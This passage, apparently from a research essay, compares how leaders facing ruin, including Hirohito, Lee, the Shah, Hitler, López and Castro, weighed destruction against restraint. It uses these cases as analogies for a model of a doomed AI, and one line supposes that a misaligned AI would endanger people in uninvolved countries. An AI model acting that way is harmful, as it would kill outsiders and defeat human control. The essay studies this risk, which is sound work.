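Bix thinks those motives ranked in the reverse order, and that Hirohito chiefly wanted "to save a politically empowered throne with himself on it". Hasegawa largely agrees. He rejects Kido's story that the emperor offered to end the war after Hiroshima whatever happened to his own safety. Kido was working hard at the time to build the legend of a benevolent emperor. Hirohito's conduct supports the two historians. If concern for his subjects' lives had been enough to move him, the bombing of dozens of Japanese cities would have given him reason to act before August. But "politically empowered" overstates his aim in the final decision, since he accepted terms that put him under a foreign general.

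The people's suffering also mattered to the court because ministers and generals feared that hungry, bombed-out citizens would turn on the monarchy. American Heritage, following the historian Noriko Kawamura, treats this fear as the central factor in Hirohito's decision to surrender. The navy minister, Mitsumasa Yonai, privately described the atomic bombs and the Soviet attack as a godsend, because they let the government surrender without admitting how worried it was about unrest at home.

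Historians have long disputed whether the atomic bomb or the Soviet attack ended the war. Frank and the historian Sadao Asada give more weight to the bomb. On 8 August, before the Soviet attack, Hirohito told Togo that the new weapon made it less and less possible to go on. Hasegawa replies that Togo was still asking Moscow for help the day after Hiroshima, and that the Big Six did not meet until the Soviets had invaded. He also finds only one account of Hirohito mentioning the bomb on 10 August, from a man who was not in the room.

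The dispute matters less for the question of motive than it seems, because either the bomb or Soviet entry would give a ruler who cares about his dynasty a reason to stop at once. After the bomb, it seemed that the Americans could destroy Japan without invading it, in which case Ketsu Go had no chance of working. Soviet entry ended the hope of mediation and raised the prospect of a communist power helping to decide the emperor's fate. Prime Minister Suzuki argued on 13 August that a delay would let the Soviets take the northern island of Hokkaido and destroy "the foundation of Japan". In the terms of the model, the bomb reduced the chance of victory, while the Soviet advance threatened to reduce what would be left after a later defeat.

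He also had to believe that the dynasty would survive, and he did. On 12 August he assured the army minister, "I have conclusive proof." The next day a telegram from the Japanese minister in Sweden reported that Washington had overruled its allies and would let the imperial system continue. The American note itself did not promise this, and the army and navy chiefs of staff had concluded that it would make Japan virtually a "slave nation".

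#### The war minister who obeyed

The army minister, Korechika Anami, had argued for all four conditions until the end. He told his colleagues that the Americans might have more than a hundred atomic bombs and that Tokyo might be next, but he still wanted to continue the war. At the first imperial conference he hinted at civil war. He could have blocked the surrender by resigning, which would have brought down the cabinet, or by joining the young officers who tried to seize the palace on the night of 14 August. Instead he signed the surrender document and refused to back the coup. *General Korechika Anami, 1887-1945* (Rickard, 2008) gives his refusal as one reason the coup failed. He killed himself early on 15 August, wearing a shirt the emperor had given him.

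The commanders in China and South-East Asia, who led between a quarter and a third of all Japanese servicemen, at first refused to surrender, and Hirohito had to send personal emissaries to persuade them. On 9 August the army's deputy chief of staff, Torashiro Kawabe, wrote in his diary that the whole nation should perish with its homeland to keep the pride of the race for ever. He cared about something beyond himself, but he favoured annihilation because surrender would not preserve it. After the emperor's decision he wrote "Alas, everything is over", and gave up the idea.

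### The Confederacy, April 1865

Eighty years earlier, the losing side in the American Civil War had split over a similar choice. Robert E. Lee commanded the main army of the Confederacy, the southern states that had left the United States to preserve slavery. On the morning of 9 April 1865, Union troops blocked the last road open to him. Edward Porter Alexander, one of Lee's artillery generals, suggested that instead of surrendering, the men could slip away through the woods with their weapons and report to the governors of their home states.

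Alexander wrote in his memoirs that Lee answered that too few men were left to affect the outcome of the war. Without food or discipline, they would have to rob to stay alive, and Union cavalry would pursue them into districts the war had not yet reached. The country would need years to recover. Lee added that younger men might go bushwhacking, but the only dignified course for him was to surrender and take the consequences.

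Those consequences could have included a treason trial and execution. But Lee also told Alexander that he expected good terms, and he was right. Ulysses S. Grant, the Union commander, let the whole army go home on a promise not to fight again, and guaranteed that the federal authorities would leave the men alone if they kept it. When a grand jury indicted Lee for treason in June, Grant insisted that the terms protected him, and the case never came to trial.

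Alexander wrote more than thirty years later, when white southerners had already made Lee a hero, so his account may flatter Lee. But Lee's letter of 20 April 1865 to Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, confirms its substance. Lee wrote that a partisan war could go on and would devastate the country, but that he saw no prospect of winning independence by it. He therefore rejected it both because it would cause suffering and because it would be futile. When a gamble has almost no chance of success, even mild concern for its victims is enough to rule it out. Lee also reached this view late. He had kept his army in the field through a winter of hunger and desertion, and surrendered only when it could no longer escape.

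Davis faced the same military disaster and wanted to continue. After abandoning his capital, Richmond, he proclaimed on 4 April that the war had entered a new phase, in which Confederate armies no longer had to guard cities and could strike wherever they chose. Historians disagree about whether he meant guerrilla warfare or a smaller, more mobile regular army. On 12 and 13 April, at Greensboro, North Carolina, two of his senior generals told him the cause was lost, and most of his cabinet agreed. He reluctantly let one of the generals, Joseph Johnston, open talks with the enemy. When the Union government rejected the first agreement, Davis's government told Johnston to disband his infantry and escape with his mounted troops, but Johnston disobeyed and surrendered. Davis still hoped to reach the forces west of the Mississippi until early May, when the officers of his cavalry escort told him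 they would help him get away but would not prolong the war. Union cavalry caught him in Georgia on 10 May, and he spent two years in prison without trial.

By then, Lee's stated concern was for the southern population and the order of its society, much of which peace could save. Davis wanted an independent Confederacy, which surrender would end. This difference fits the theory well, but the two men also faced different personal risks. Lee was surrounded by an army whose commander he trusted to be lenient, whereas Davis was still at liberty and, as head of the rebel government, had more to fear from a court. The federal government also offered a reward for his capture on 2 May, accusing him of helping to plan Abraham Lincoln's murder. Davis's stubbornness could therefore have come from fear for himself rather than devotion to independence.

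### Iran, 1978–79

Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the Shah of Iran, faced a revolution with his armed forces intact. He had some 400,000 men under arms, and several of his generals wanted to use them. In September 1978 he declared martial law, and soldiers killed dozens of demonstrators in Tehran's Jaleh Square. He then alternated between force and concession instead of ordering a general crackdown. On 6 November he appointed a military government and told the nation in a broadcast that he had heard the voice of its revolution. He left the country on 16 January 1979. The army declared itself neutral on 11 February, and the monarchy fell.

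The Shah's restraint was relative. The Iranian researcher Emadeddin Baghi later counted about 2,800 people killed in the revolution, which is a great many, though far fewer than an army of that size could have killed. In *Answer to History*, the memoir he wrote in exile, the Shah said that a sovereign, unlike a dictator, may not save his throne by shedding his countrymen's blood. He had lost his throne by then and wanted history to think well of him. The statement is therefore good evidence that he cared about his reputation in 1980, but only weak evidence of why he held back in 1978.

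Evidence beyond his memoir also supports the dynastic explanation. French doctors had diagnosed the Shah's cancer in 1974, and he kept it secret from nearly everyone. His heir, Reza, turned eighteen in October 1978. If the Shah had kept power through a massacre, he would have had little time left to rule, and his inexperienced son would have inherited a people who hated the family. The Shah also knew from experience that a dynasty could survive a ruler's departure. He had taken the throne in 1941, when his father abdicated under British and Soviet pressure and went into exile. In 1953 he had fled abroad and returned within a week, after a coup backed by the United States and Britain. When he left in 1979, a regency council and a prime minister he had appointed stayed behind, so the monarchy formally continued.

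But the dynasty had also existed in June 1963, when Reza was two and troops shot down large numbers of protesters and restored order. The prime minister, Asadollah Alam, took charge of that crackdown and later claimed credit for it. Perhaps the Shah had never been willing to give such orders himself, and after Alam died in April 1978 he had no one to give them for him. After a heart attack in December, the Shah's military prime minister, Gholam Reza Azhari, told the American ambassador, William Sullivan, that the country was lost because the king could not make up his mind.

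Illness may have worsened the Shah's indecision, since visitors that autumn found him listless and depressed. Mixed messages from Washington may also have worsened it. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the American national security adviser, telephoned him in early November to promise full support, while the State Department pressed for a political settlement. In late December the Shah asked Sullivan whether Washington would back an "iron fist" policy, and Sullivan told him that the decision was his own. The question counts against the account in the Shah's memoirs, because a man determined to spare his people would have had little need to ask it. It suggests that he was at least still considering mass repression, and perhaps that he wanted someone else to take responsibility for it.

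Concern for the succession probably made him less willing to use force, but the evidence is too mixed to call it the main cause. A healthier or more decisive man with the same hopes for his son might have ordered the crackdown in September, when it was more likely to work.

### Whether it mattered that something would survive

Lee and Davis come closest to a controlled comparison, because they served the same cause and faced the same military facts in the same month. Lee, the one whose goal could survive surrender, gave in first. Hirohito also surrendered once he was confident that his dynasty would outlast the defeat. Yet the dynasty's chances had been no worse in June, when Tokyo had not yet asked Washington about terms. He held out then because he hoped to get something better. In Japan, at least, the prospect of the dynasty's survival was not enough to produce restraint until fighting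 on for better terms had also lost its appeal.

Belief in that prospect also may not be what causes a leader to stop, because one who has already decided to stop has every reason to find the enemy's terms acceptable. Hirohito and his chiefs of staff read the same American note, and each side took it to support the policy it preferred. The Shah's regency council lasted only weeks, so if hope for the dynasty did restrain him, that hope was mistaken. It would still have restrained him as much as a well-founded hope.

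A more serious difficulty is that surrendering was also the safer choice for Hirohito and Lee, as leaving was for the Shah. Hirohito reigned until his death in 1989, Lee became the president of a college, and the Shah died of his illness in Cairo eighteen months after leaving Iran. Each had some reason to expect to live longer by stopping than by fighting to the end, so unlike the doomed leader in the model, none of them had to give up a real chance of saving himself for the sake of what he valued.

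Anami thought the surrender was wrong and could have stopped it, at least for a time, but he let it go ahead because Emperor Hirohito had asked him to. He was ready to die and did not act to save his life. His restraint therefore depended less on his own judgement of what would survive than on Hirohito's, and if Hirohito had ordered the final battle, the same loyalty would have led Anami to fight it.

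## Leaders who chose destruction

Anami obeyed an emperor who had decided to end the war. In Germany five months earlier, Albert Speer, the minister of armaments, disobeyed Hitler, who wanted to destroy his own country before he lost it.

### Germany, March–April 1945

By the middle of March 1945, American troops had crossed the Rhine at Remagen, and the last German offensive of the war had failed in Hungary. On 19 March Hitler issued what historians call the Nero Decree, after the emperor who, according to legend, set fire to Rome. The decree, published in English as *Hitler's "Scorched Earth" Decree (Nero Decree)* in the German Historical Institute's GHDI document collection, ordered the destruction of every transport, communications, industrial and supply installation in the Reich that the enemy might use, then or later. Hitler made the army responsible for destroying military targets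 and the Gauleiters, the Nazi Party's regional bosses, responsible for destroying factories and utilities.

Further orders followed, which Speer summarised in his testimony to the International Military Tribunal in June 1946 (Nuremberg Trials Project, *Transcript for IMT*). The Gauleiters had to destroy waterworks, gasworks and stores of food and clothing, and the army had to leave a "traffic desert" without bridges, locomotives or ships. Martin Bormann, who ran the party's central office, ordered the inhabitants of threatened regions to walk to the middle of the country with the foreign workers and prisoners of war, although nobody had arranged to feed them. Speer thought these orders would have caused a famine.

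Hitler argued on military grounds that it was a mistake to spare installations in the hope of using them again after Germany had recaptured the lost territory, because the enemy would leave only scorched earth when it retreated. His order ruled out the milder method of removing key parts from factories, which would have denied them to the Allies for a while but left Germans able to repair them. Hitler's reasoning makes sense for blowing up a bridge in front of an advancing army, but much less for destroying clothing stores, since the Allies brought their own supplies. Speer had also just told Hitler in a memorandum that the economy would certainly collapse within four to eight weeks, so Germany had little prospect of recapturing anything.

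Hitler may not have believed him. According to *The Goebbels Diaries* (1978), the last diaries of the propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels, Hitler still thought in early March that he could come to terms with Stalin, and on 21 March he had great hopes for new jet aircraft. If so, he was still gambling for resurrection, and his military reason was poor but perhaps sincere.

#### The remarks in Speer's letter

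The evidence for a darker motive is a letter that Speer wrote to Hitler on 29 March about their conversation on the evening of 18 March, when Speer submitted his memorandum. According to the letter, Hitler said that if the war was lost, the nation would be lost too. He said there was no need to consider what the people would require for even a very primitive existence, and that it was better to destroy these things. The nation had proved to be the weaker one, he said, and the future belonged to the stronger nation in the east. He added that the survivors would be the less valuable Germans anyway, because the good ones were dead.

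Only Speer recorded the conversation with Hitler, as Hennig (2020) points out in *Der 18. und der 19. März*. Hennig still finds the reported words believable, because Hitler spoke of the Germans with contempt on other occasions. Speer testified that Hitler had told the Gauleiters in the summer of 1944 that a defeated German people would have failed the test of history. Better evidence, which does not depend on Speer, comes from November 1941, when German armies were close to Moscow. Hitler told the visiting foreign ministers of Denmark and Croatia that if the Germans ever lost the strength to sacrifice themselves for their existence, they should perish, and he would shed no tears for them. This shows that he held the belief before he faced ruin.

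Speer also meant to hand the letter to Hitler, who would have recognised an invented conversation. But Speer testified that Hitler refused to take it, so Hitler never confirmed or corrected the account. The letter is also not a frank statement of Speer's own views. Eleven days after predicting certain collapse, he wrote in it that until their conversation he had believed "with all my heart" in a successful end to the war. He promised to keep working with the greatest energy if Hitler changed course. In court he read out the passage about Hitler's contempt for the nation but stopped before the lines about his own belief and his promise, although his lawyer had put the letter in evidence.

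#### Indifference, spite or ideology

Hitler reportedly said it was better to destroy what the German people needed, which goes beyond indifference to them. German History in Documents and Images interprets his Nero Decree as an attempt to punish the population for its defeat, which would make it a clear case of spite.

Hitler's behaviour over the next fortnight fits less well with a wish to punish his people. On 29 March he demanded that Speer declare the war not lost. Speer refused, and Hitler gave him a day to reconsider. Speer returned with only a general promise of loyalty, and Hitler gave him control of the demolitions. The National WWII Museum's *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall* suggests that Hitler knew Speer would almost certainly obstruct them. A leader set on punishing his people could have given the job to Bormann. Hitler softened the order on 30 March and again on 7 April,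 so his wish to punish, if he had one, was too weak to withstand a favourite minister's objections. He may also have lacked the power to insist. The historian Ian Kershaw, whom the museum quotes, calls the failure to carry out the order the first obvious sign that Hitler's authority was fading. Hennig cautiously concludes that Hitler was at the very least indifferent to his people.

Other historians emphasise what Hitler believed. Ulrich Herbert, in an interview with von Lüpke and Harms (2020), *Historiker zum Ende des 2. Weltkriegs*, distrusts every attempt to explain Hitler's last orders by mental decline. He thinks they expressed Hitler's ideology that a people that had proved weaker would not and should not have a future. Ulrich Schlie gives more weight to Hitler's loss of touch with reality, but also considers him fanatical and thinks he equated his own fate with the nation's, according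 to *Prof. Dr. Ulrich Schlie on Hitler's “Nero Order” of 19 March 1945* (2025), a notice from CASSIS, a research centre at the University of Bonn. Speer said much the same in court, and added that Hitler blamed the German people for the defeat but never himself.

Ideology and spite are largely compatible explanations here. A leader who spites a people must believe they are unworthy, and Hitler's idea of history as a contest between races gave him a reason to believe this of Germans as soon as Germany lost. If Germany had won, the same idea would not have harmed Germans, so his warm words about them in 1940 would have been a poor guide to what he would do in 1945.

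Herbert notes that when Hindenburg and Ludendorff, who led the German army in the First World War, gave up the fight in 1918, they mainly wanted to keep a working army for the years after the war. The army could survive defeat if they stopped in time. In 1945, he says, nobody in the higher ranks was thinking about whether Germany would need an army afterwards.

#### What Hitler still cared about

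Early on 29 April, with Soviet troops in Berlin, Hitler dictated the document published as *Adolf Hitler's Final Political Testament*. He killed himself the next day. In the testament, he claimed that love of his people had guided everything he had done for thirty years. The testament is propaganda, and this claim deserves little trust, but his instructions are better evidence of what he wanted because he would not live to benefit from them. He asked the armed forces to keep fighting and hoped that German officers would one day consider it impossible to surrender any town or district. He told his successors to uphold the race laws and keep persecuting the Jews, whom he blamed for the war. He also expelled Hermann Göring and Heinrich Himmler, two of his oldest associates, from the party, partly because of secret negotiations with the enemy.

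In his political testament, Hitler wrote that the soldiers' sacrifice and his own death would lead to "a radiant renaissance" of the Nazi movement, whose work would take centuries. He would have had no reason to write this if he had cared only about his own life. Herbert thinks he also wanted to be remembered as a soldier who had fought at the front to the end. So Hitler still cared about his cause and his reputation after he had stopped caring about living Germans, and more of them died each day he prolonged the fighting to set an example.

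Hitler's private will, signed at the same hour, shows an ordinary concern that his siblings, his mother-in-law and his old secretaries have enough for a modest, simple life. Yet six weeks earlier, if Speer's letter is accurate, he had refused to leave the nation the means for even a primitive existence.

These wishes are hard to reconcile, because a movement that was to revive over centuries needed Germans to revive it, and in March Hitler had apparently dismissed the survivors as inferior. Perhaps he never noticed the contradiction, or perhaps by April he was thinking only of his legend. Either way, he wanted posterity to exist, as Scheffler would expect, though he was willing to sacrifice the people then alive.

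### The people who were meant to carry out the order

Speer testified that he began obstructing the destruction of industry before the decree. In February he stopped the production of explosives for industrial use, so that stocks at the mines would run down. After 19 March he had explosives in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, thrown down mine shafts, and he gave important plants submachine guns to fight off demolition squads. He toured the threatened areas and urged army commanders and local officials not to comply. A senior official in Bormann's office held up the evacuation orders. Once Hitler had put him back in charge, Speer reissued his earlier instructions for protecting industry without showing them to Hitler. On 5 April he sent out six orders to spare railway lines, using a general's name without authority.

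He told the court that this had been neither very difficult nor very dangerous, because by then any reasonable man was glad to get a sensible order as long as someone else took responsibility for it.

Resistance in the towns was riskier. In *Das Ende*, Kershaw (2011) describes local groups, often led by women and sometimes by a priest or a doctor, that tried to save their home towns. If they were lucky, the mayor or the military commander supported them. Much depended on whether SS men or fanatical army units were nearby. Herbert adds that Nazis often shot citizens, sometimes within hours of the end, for trying to negotiate with the Allies or hanging out white flags too early.

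Much was still lost. Deutschlandmuseum's *Hitler's "Nero Order" Badge* observes that many commanders ignored the decree, but that almost all the Rhine bridges were destroyed and only a lack of time prevented worse. The bridges are poor evidence of the decree's effect, because Goebbels's diary mentions blown Rhine bridges on 5 March, two weeks before Hitler issued it. Armies in retreat normally blow up bridges, so the officers had a sound military reason to obey, and Hitler had just had several of their colleagues shot for failing to destroy one. Speer admitted that he had little success in stopping the demolition of bridges, and that the results were visible all over Germany, Austria and Poland.

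Disobedience also depended on whose country was being destroyed. Hennig points out that since 1943 the army and the SS had willingly carried out orders to destroy everything as they retreated through occupied eastern and south-eastern Europe, but they grew reluctant when the factories and waterworks were German. Speer and his allies also did not end the war itself. Speer told the court that Hitler's leading advisers never jointly asked him to make peace, because they saw themselves as experts or as men who took orders. More than a million German soldiers died in the first five months of 1945, so the continued fighting did far more harm than the demolitions that officials prevented would have done.

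#### Can Speer be believed?

Speer gave this account while on trial for his life. According to The Past's *How Albert Speer fooled the world*, he feared a death sentence for using slave labour, among other crimes. The judges sentenced Fritz Sauckel, who had procured forced workers for Speer's factories, to death and gave Speer twenty years in prison. Speer also told the court that he had planned to kill Hitler in February by putting poison gas into the bunker's air intake, but gave up when he found that Hitler had ordered a four-metre chimney built around the intake. A colleague confirmed that Speer had asked him for gas, but nobody can know whether he would have used it.

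In *The Making of a Gentleman Nazi*, Roy (2016) rejects Speer's version of the scorched-earth episode. Using confidential speeches, an office chronicle kept by a friend and letters that Speer smuggled out of prison, she argues that he protected industry so that it could keep making weapons and Germany could keep fighting, and not at all out of concern for his countrymen. A forgotten memorandum of 18 March, which Schwendemann (2003) drew attention to in *Drastic Measures to Defend the Reich at the Oder and the Rhine*, supports her argument. In it, Speer proposed concentrating Germany's remaining forces on the Oder and the Rhine to prolong the war, still hoping for better terms than unconditional surrender.

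Speer would answer that he gave trains carrying food and seed priority over those carrying arms, and that arms production had practically ended by mid-March. Two former colleagues testified about his efforts to secure food. However, Roy warns that Speer's old associates benefited from his good name, because it helped excuse them too. Speer could have had both motives, since a minister who hopes to negotiate also wants some of his country to survive.

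There is evidence for the obstruction besides Speer's own account. On 30 March Goebbels, who had no reason to help Speer's future defence, noted in his diary that Speer had won some relaxation of the decree despite Hitler's criticism. Roy's argument therefore changes the explanation for the restraint but not its result. Speer was forty, hoped for a career after Hitler, and joined the short-lived government that succeeded Hitler's. A subordinate who expects to outlive the leader has a selfish reason to save what the leader is willing to destroy.

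Many subordinates in the SS and Gestapo had not expected to survive the war, according to Herbert. He describes how Gestapo and other German units in the Sauerland, a hilly region near the Ruhr, shot thousands of forced labourers in the last days or hours before throwing away their uniforms. These men were also more fanatical than Speer's engineers, so despair was probably not the only cause of the killings.

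### The Goebbels children

Joseph and Magda Goebbels moved into Hitler's bunker in April with their six children, aged four to twelve. Others in the bunker offered to take the children out of Berlin, but Magda refused. On 1 May, the day after Hitler's suicide, she had the children drugged and then killed with cyanide, and she and Joseph took their own lives. Accounts differ on whether she or an SS doctor gave the children the poison.

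Both parents had written to Harald Quandt, Magda's adult son from her first marriage, on 28 April. Magda told him that the world after Hitler and National Socialism would not be worth living in. She wrote that the children were too good for it and that a merciful God would understand her. Joseph wanted the family to set an example of loyalty that could later give Germany courage. In a note attached to Hitler's testament, he claimed that the children would have agreed if they had been old enough to speak.

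Magda's writing suggests that she cared about her children. In terms of the earlier model, she believed that D, the value of the family's fate after defeat, was negative, or worse than death. If D is −0.5, then even with no chance of victory (p = 0), a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe adds 0.05λ to the gamble's value. A higher λ, meaning more love, then gives a leader more reason to accept the risk. Love restrains leaders only if they think their loved ones could have a tolerable life under the enemy.

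Magda's letter may have hidden other feelings, such as fear of Soviet revenge or a wish that nobody else raise her children. Joseph's interest in making an example of them is hard to call love. The couple were also unusual among leading Nazis in killing their children. Göring's wife and daughter survived, as did Speer's six children, and Bormann's wife took her children to northern Italy. Bormann believed in the cause as firmly as Goebbels did and died trying to escape from Berlin, but his family evidently thought life after Hitler was possible. Outside the elite, hundreds of people in the small town of Demmin killed themselves when the Red Army arrived, and some parents killed their children first. Most had no position to lose, so they most likely acted out of terror of the conquerors.

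### Paraguay, 1864–70

Francisco Solano López inherited the presidency of Paraguay from his father in 1862. He went to war with Brazil at the end of 1864 and attacked Argentina in 1865. Brazil and Argentina joined Uruguay in the Triple Alliance, and the three countries agreed in a secret treaty to fight until they had overthrown his government. The treaty promised to respect Paraguay's independence but gave Brazil and Argentina large areas of disputed land. After Britain published the text in 1866, López could plausibly tell his people that they were fighting for their country's survival.

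López had chances to end the war. In September 1866 he met the Argentine president, Bartolomé Mitre, and offered to negotiate, but he would not give up power. Ten days later his troops repelled a huge assault at Curupayty with very few losses, which must have encouraged him. In 1867 a British diplomat, Gerald Gould, brought a proposal that would have preserved Paraguay's independence and territory if López retired to Europe, but López refused it.

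López's refusal to go into exile is hard to explain by a single motive. He had reason to accept if he cared only about his own life, or if he cared about his country and trusted the terms. He may have expected the allies to break their word, thought that he could still win, or been unable to imagine Paraguay without himself at its head.

The first two explanations are less convincing after January 1869, when the allies occupied the capital, Asunción. López retreated into the interior with the remains of his army and crowds of hungry civilians. At Acosta Ñu in August, a rearguard made up largely of boys and old men fought the Brazilian army. Brazilian soldiers killed López on 1 March 1870. Witnesses disagreed about whether his last words were that he was dying for his country or with it.

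Paraguay's losses were enormous, but historians dispute how large. Vera Blinn Reber estimated in 1988 that the country lost between 9% and 18% of its pre-war population. In 1999 Thomas Whigham and Barbara Potthast used a newly found census from 1870 to argue for 60% to 69%. Much of the gap comes from different estimates of the pre-war population, and critics of the higher figure suspect that the census takers missed many survivors. Disease and hunger killed far more people than battle did. Even an exact figure would not be enough to tell what López wanted. The Brazilian emperor, Pedro II, also shares responsibility for the last years of the war because he would not make peace until López was gone.

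Fear influenced Francisco Solano López, but he seems to have feared his own side as much as the enemy. In 1868 he had hundreds of suspected conspirators tortured and executed, including one of his brothers, two brothers-in-law and the bishop of Asunción. He imprisoned his sisters and later turned on his mother. His affection had narrowed to his companion, Eliza Lynch, and their children. That December, shortly before what looked like a final defeat, he signed his property over to Lynch and asked the American minister to protect the children. Their eldest son, a fifteen-year-old colonel, died on the same day as his father.

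Much of the evidence that López was a deluded tyrant comes from the victors or from foreigners who had worked for him and fallen out with him. Paraguayan nationalists later made him a hero, and the government honoured him as one in 1936. But he did help create the conditions for delusion, because an officer who reported that the war was lost risked a charge of treason. The purge also removed the people most likely to stop him. Nobody in Paraguay had, as Speer did, both enough standing to disobey and a reasonable hope of surviving it. Patriotism is a fair explanation for López's conduct in 1866, but by 1869 he was using up the country he claimed to defend, and he seems to have stopped distinguishing its survival from his own.

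### Kuwait, 1991

When a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991, Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells. Firefighters put out the last one in November. The fires had some military purpose, because the smoke made it harder for pilots to find targets. The plan probably began as a deterrent, since Iraqi engineers had mined the wells months earlier and President Saddam Hussein had threatened to destroy them if the coalition attacked.

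Most of Kuwait's oil fires started around the beginning of the ground offensive on 24 February, when deterrence had failed and the Iraqi army was about to leave. Smoke may help an army retreat, but creating it doesn't require burning nearly every oilfield in the country. Revenge is a likely motive, since Saddam had accused Kuwait of stealing Iraqi oil and driving down the price. He could also expect to gain if a competitor stopped exporting. Either way, he destroyed a rival's wealth rather than his own, and he left his chemical weapons unused.

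Saddam held on to power for another twelve years. The coalition had no mandate to overthrow him, and he may not have thought in February that he was doomed. The fires are therefore better evidence of how he treated an enemy than of how he would have acted when facing certain ruin.

### Unusual leaders and ordinary ones

Hitler and López had both come to treat the nation as an extension of themselves. Such a leader may sincerely say he cares about the nation and still see nothing worth saving in a country that has gone on without him. Saddam did not fit this description in 1991, because he gave up Kuwait and kept his own state.

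How much these leaders destroyed depended heavily on other people. German officials with a future to protect saved many factories, whereas López had killed or frightened those who might have resisted him. Subordinates can restrain a leader in this way only if the leader needs many of them to carry out the destruction. Wrecking Germany took thousands of people, and each of them could delay, hide the explosives or lose the order.

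These leaders are famous because they were extreme, so their cases don't show how common such behaviour is. Few readers could name more than a handful of the leaders in Goemans's data who lost power irregularly. Many had no time or means to destroy anything, and their motives remain unknown. Others could have done a great deal of damage but left quietly, which gave historians little to write about.

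## What threatened leaders did with weapons of mass destruction

Hitler's demolition orders mainly endangered Germans, and Saddam's oil fires mainly harmed Kuwait. A misaligned AI would also endanger people in countries that had no part in the war. The nearest historical comparison is with weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical and biological), because a leader who uses them can kill large numbers of outsiders. Nuclear weapons are the closest match, but more of the rulers who fell had poison gas, which does far less damage.

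### Cuba, October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade. Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader, had expected an American invasion since April 1961, when his forces defeated an army of exiles backed by the CIA. In the early hours of 27 October he went to the Soviet ambassador, Aleksandr Alekseev, and stayed until seven drafting a letter to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

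In *Fidel Castro's Letter*, Castro predicted an American attack within one to three days. He thought an air strike was more likely than an invasion, and he proposed no nuclear response to an air strike. But he wrote that if the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, the Soviet Union must never let them strike it first with nuclear weapons. He argued that such an invasion would be the moment to remove the danger forever, however "harsh and terrible" the solution.

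According to Blight and Lang's *Dark Beyond Darkness* (2018), Alekseev cabled Moscow that he had asked Castro whether he wanted the Soviet Union to strike first. Castro replied that he did not want to say so directly, but that if the Americans attacked Cuba, "we should wipe them off the face of the earth". Castro thought there was only a 5% chance that they would not attack.

Castro told a conference in Havana in 1992 that everyone in Cuba, himself included, had been resigned to disappearing. He can't have been gambling for resurrection, because a nuclear war would not have saved him or his country.

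Castro's account of why he accepted the missiles suggests that he still cared about the socialist bloc as well as Cuba's defence. In *Castro Addresses Conference* (1992), he said that the Cuban leadership disliked the missiles because they would make the island look like a Soviet base and damage the revolution's image in Latin America. He would have refused them if they had served only to defend Cuba. He accepted them because they would strengthen the whole bloc, and Cuba could hardly expect other socialist countries to risk war for one another while avoiding danger itself. Castro was speaking thirty years later and had reason to present Cuba as a volunteer rather than a dependant. But he also appealed to the Soviet Union's safety in his 1962 letter, and Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) interprets that letter as showing a readiness to sacrifice Cuba for socialism.

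A leader devoted to a cause can favour mass death in this way without wishing for death itself. Castro expected Cuba to be destroyed once an invasion began, whatever he advised, so only the bloc's fate could still count for or against a strike. Suppose that the bloc would keep a tenth of its value if the Americans struck first, two-fifths if the Soviet Union did, and all of it if nobody did. Someone who cares only about the bloc should then want to strike first if the chance of an American first strike is above two in three. This calculation leaves out the deaths of some 185 million Americans. As in Tan's model of the AI race, the answer depends on what the leader believes about the enemy, and Castro thought the Americans were likely to strike first.

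Blight and Lang put more weight on honour. They describe a Cuban tradition of refusing to surrender or negotiate and of killing as many enemies as possible before dying. By that tradition, a nuclear strike would turn a meaningless slaughter into martyrdom. Much of this appears in commentary that they insert between the lines of Castro's letter. Castro doesn't mention martyrdom in the letter, and he promises to hope for peace until the last moment. His remark to Alekseev supports them better, because it suggests that he was motivated by hatred as well as strategy. Either motive would have led him to recommend the same thing.

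#### Khrushchev's answer

Khrushchev was trying to end the crisis when Castro's letter arrived. According to his son Sergei, whom Blight and Lang cite, he called the idea insane and complained that Castro was preparing to die and wanted to drag the Soviet Union with him. A day earlier, he had assured Kennedy in the *Khrushchev Telegram to JFK Oct 26* that only "lunatics or suicides" would want to destroy the world before they died.

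His 30 October reply to Castro, which appears in Castro and Khrushchev's *Cuban Missile Crisis* (2015), was gentler. He called the proposal wrong because it would have started a world war in which Cuba burned first and the whole bloc suffered greatly. "We struggle against imperialism, not in order to die", he wrote, but to lose as little as possible and win more later. He added that survivors would have blamed their leaders for failing to prevent the war.

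Both men argued from the interests of world communism. Khrushchev thought it could recover from a retreat but might not recover from a nuclear war, while Castro thought that after an invasion the war was coming anyway. Khrushchev could also expect to survive a retreat himself, and when his colleagues removed him two years later, they gave him a pension. Castro could only recommend a nuclear strike, which is easier than ordering one, because the Soviets kept control of the warheads. Nobody can know whether he would have given the order himself.

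#### Did Castro regret it?

On 31 October Castro wrote back that Khrushchev had misread him. According to dwkcommentaries' *Fidel Castro—Nikita Khrushchev Messages During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*, he denied wanting the Soviet Union to be the aggressor and said he had meant a response to an attack on Cuba and the Soviet troops there. He added that the Cubans knew a nuclear war would annihilate them but had not asked Khrushchev to yield. In 1992 Alekseev blamed the misunderstanding on the Soviet translators' imperfect Spanish. But in a 1962 Soviet report held by the University of Maryland, an official tells Castro that the translation was correct and that Moscow had fully understood the condition.

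In 2010 the American journalist Jeffrey Goldberg asked Castro whether his advice still seemed logical. Castro answered that after what he had seen, and knowing what he now knew, "it wasn't worth it all". Newspapers reported this as regret, but within days Castro said that Goldberg had misunderstood him. According to *Comments were misinterpreted, Fidel Castro says* (Tamayo 2010), he explained that he had been speaking with "profound irony" about a drunken Russian president who later gave military secrets to the Americans. On that account he regretted having trusted Moscow, and he repeated that a country in the Soviet Union's position should not have waited for the first blow. His one apparent expression of regret is therefore weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

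### Germany's nerve agents

Hitler had chemical weapons that his enemies could not match. Before the war, German chemists had discovered tabun, a nerve agent that paralyses the muscles used for breathing. Weapons and Warfare puts the stock at the end of the war at about 12,000 tons. By April 1945 Hitler knew he was finished, and he had shown little concern for the survival of his own people, let alone anyone else's. He still did not use tabun, which suggests that ruin is not enough to make an indifferent or spiteful leader use every weapon he has.

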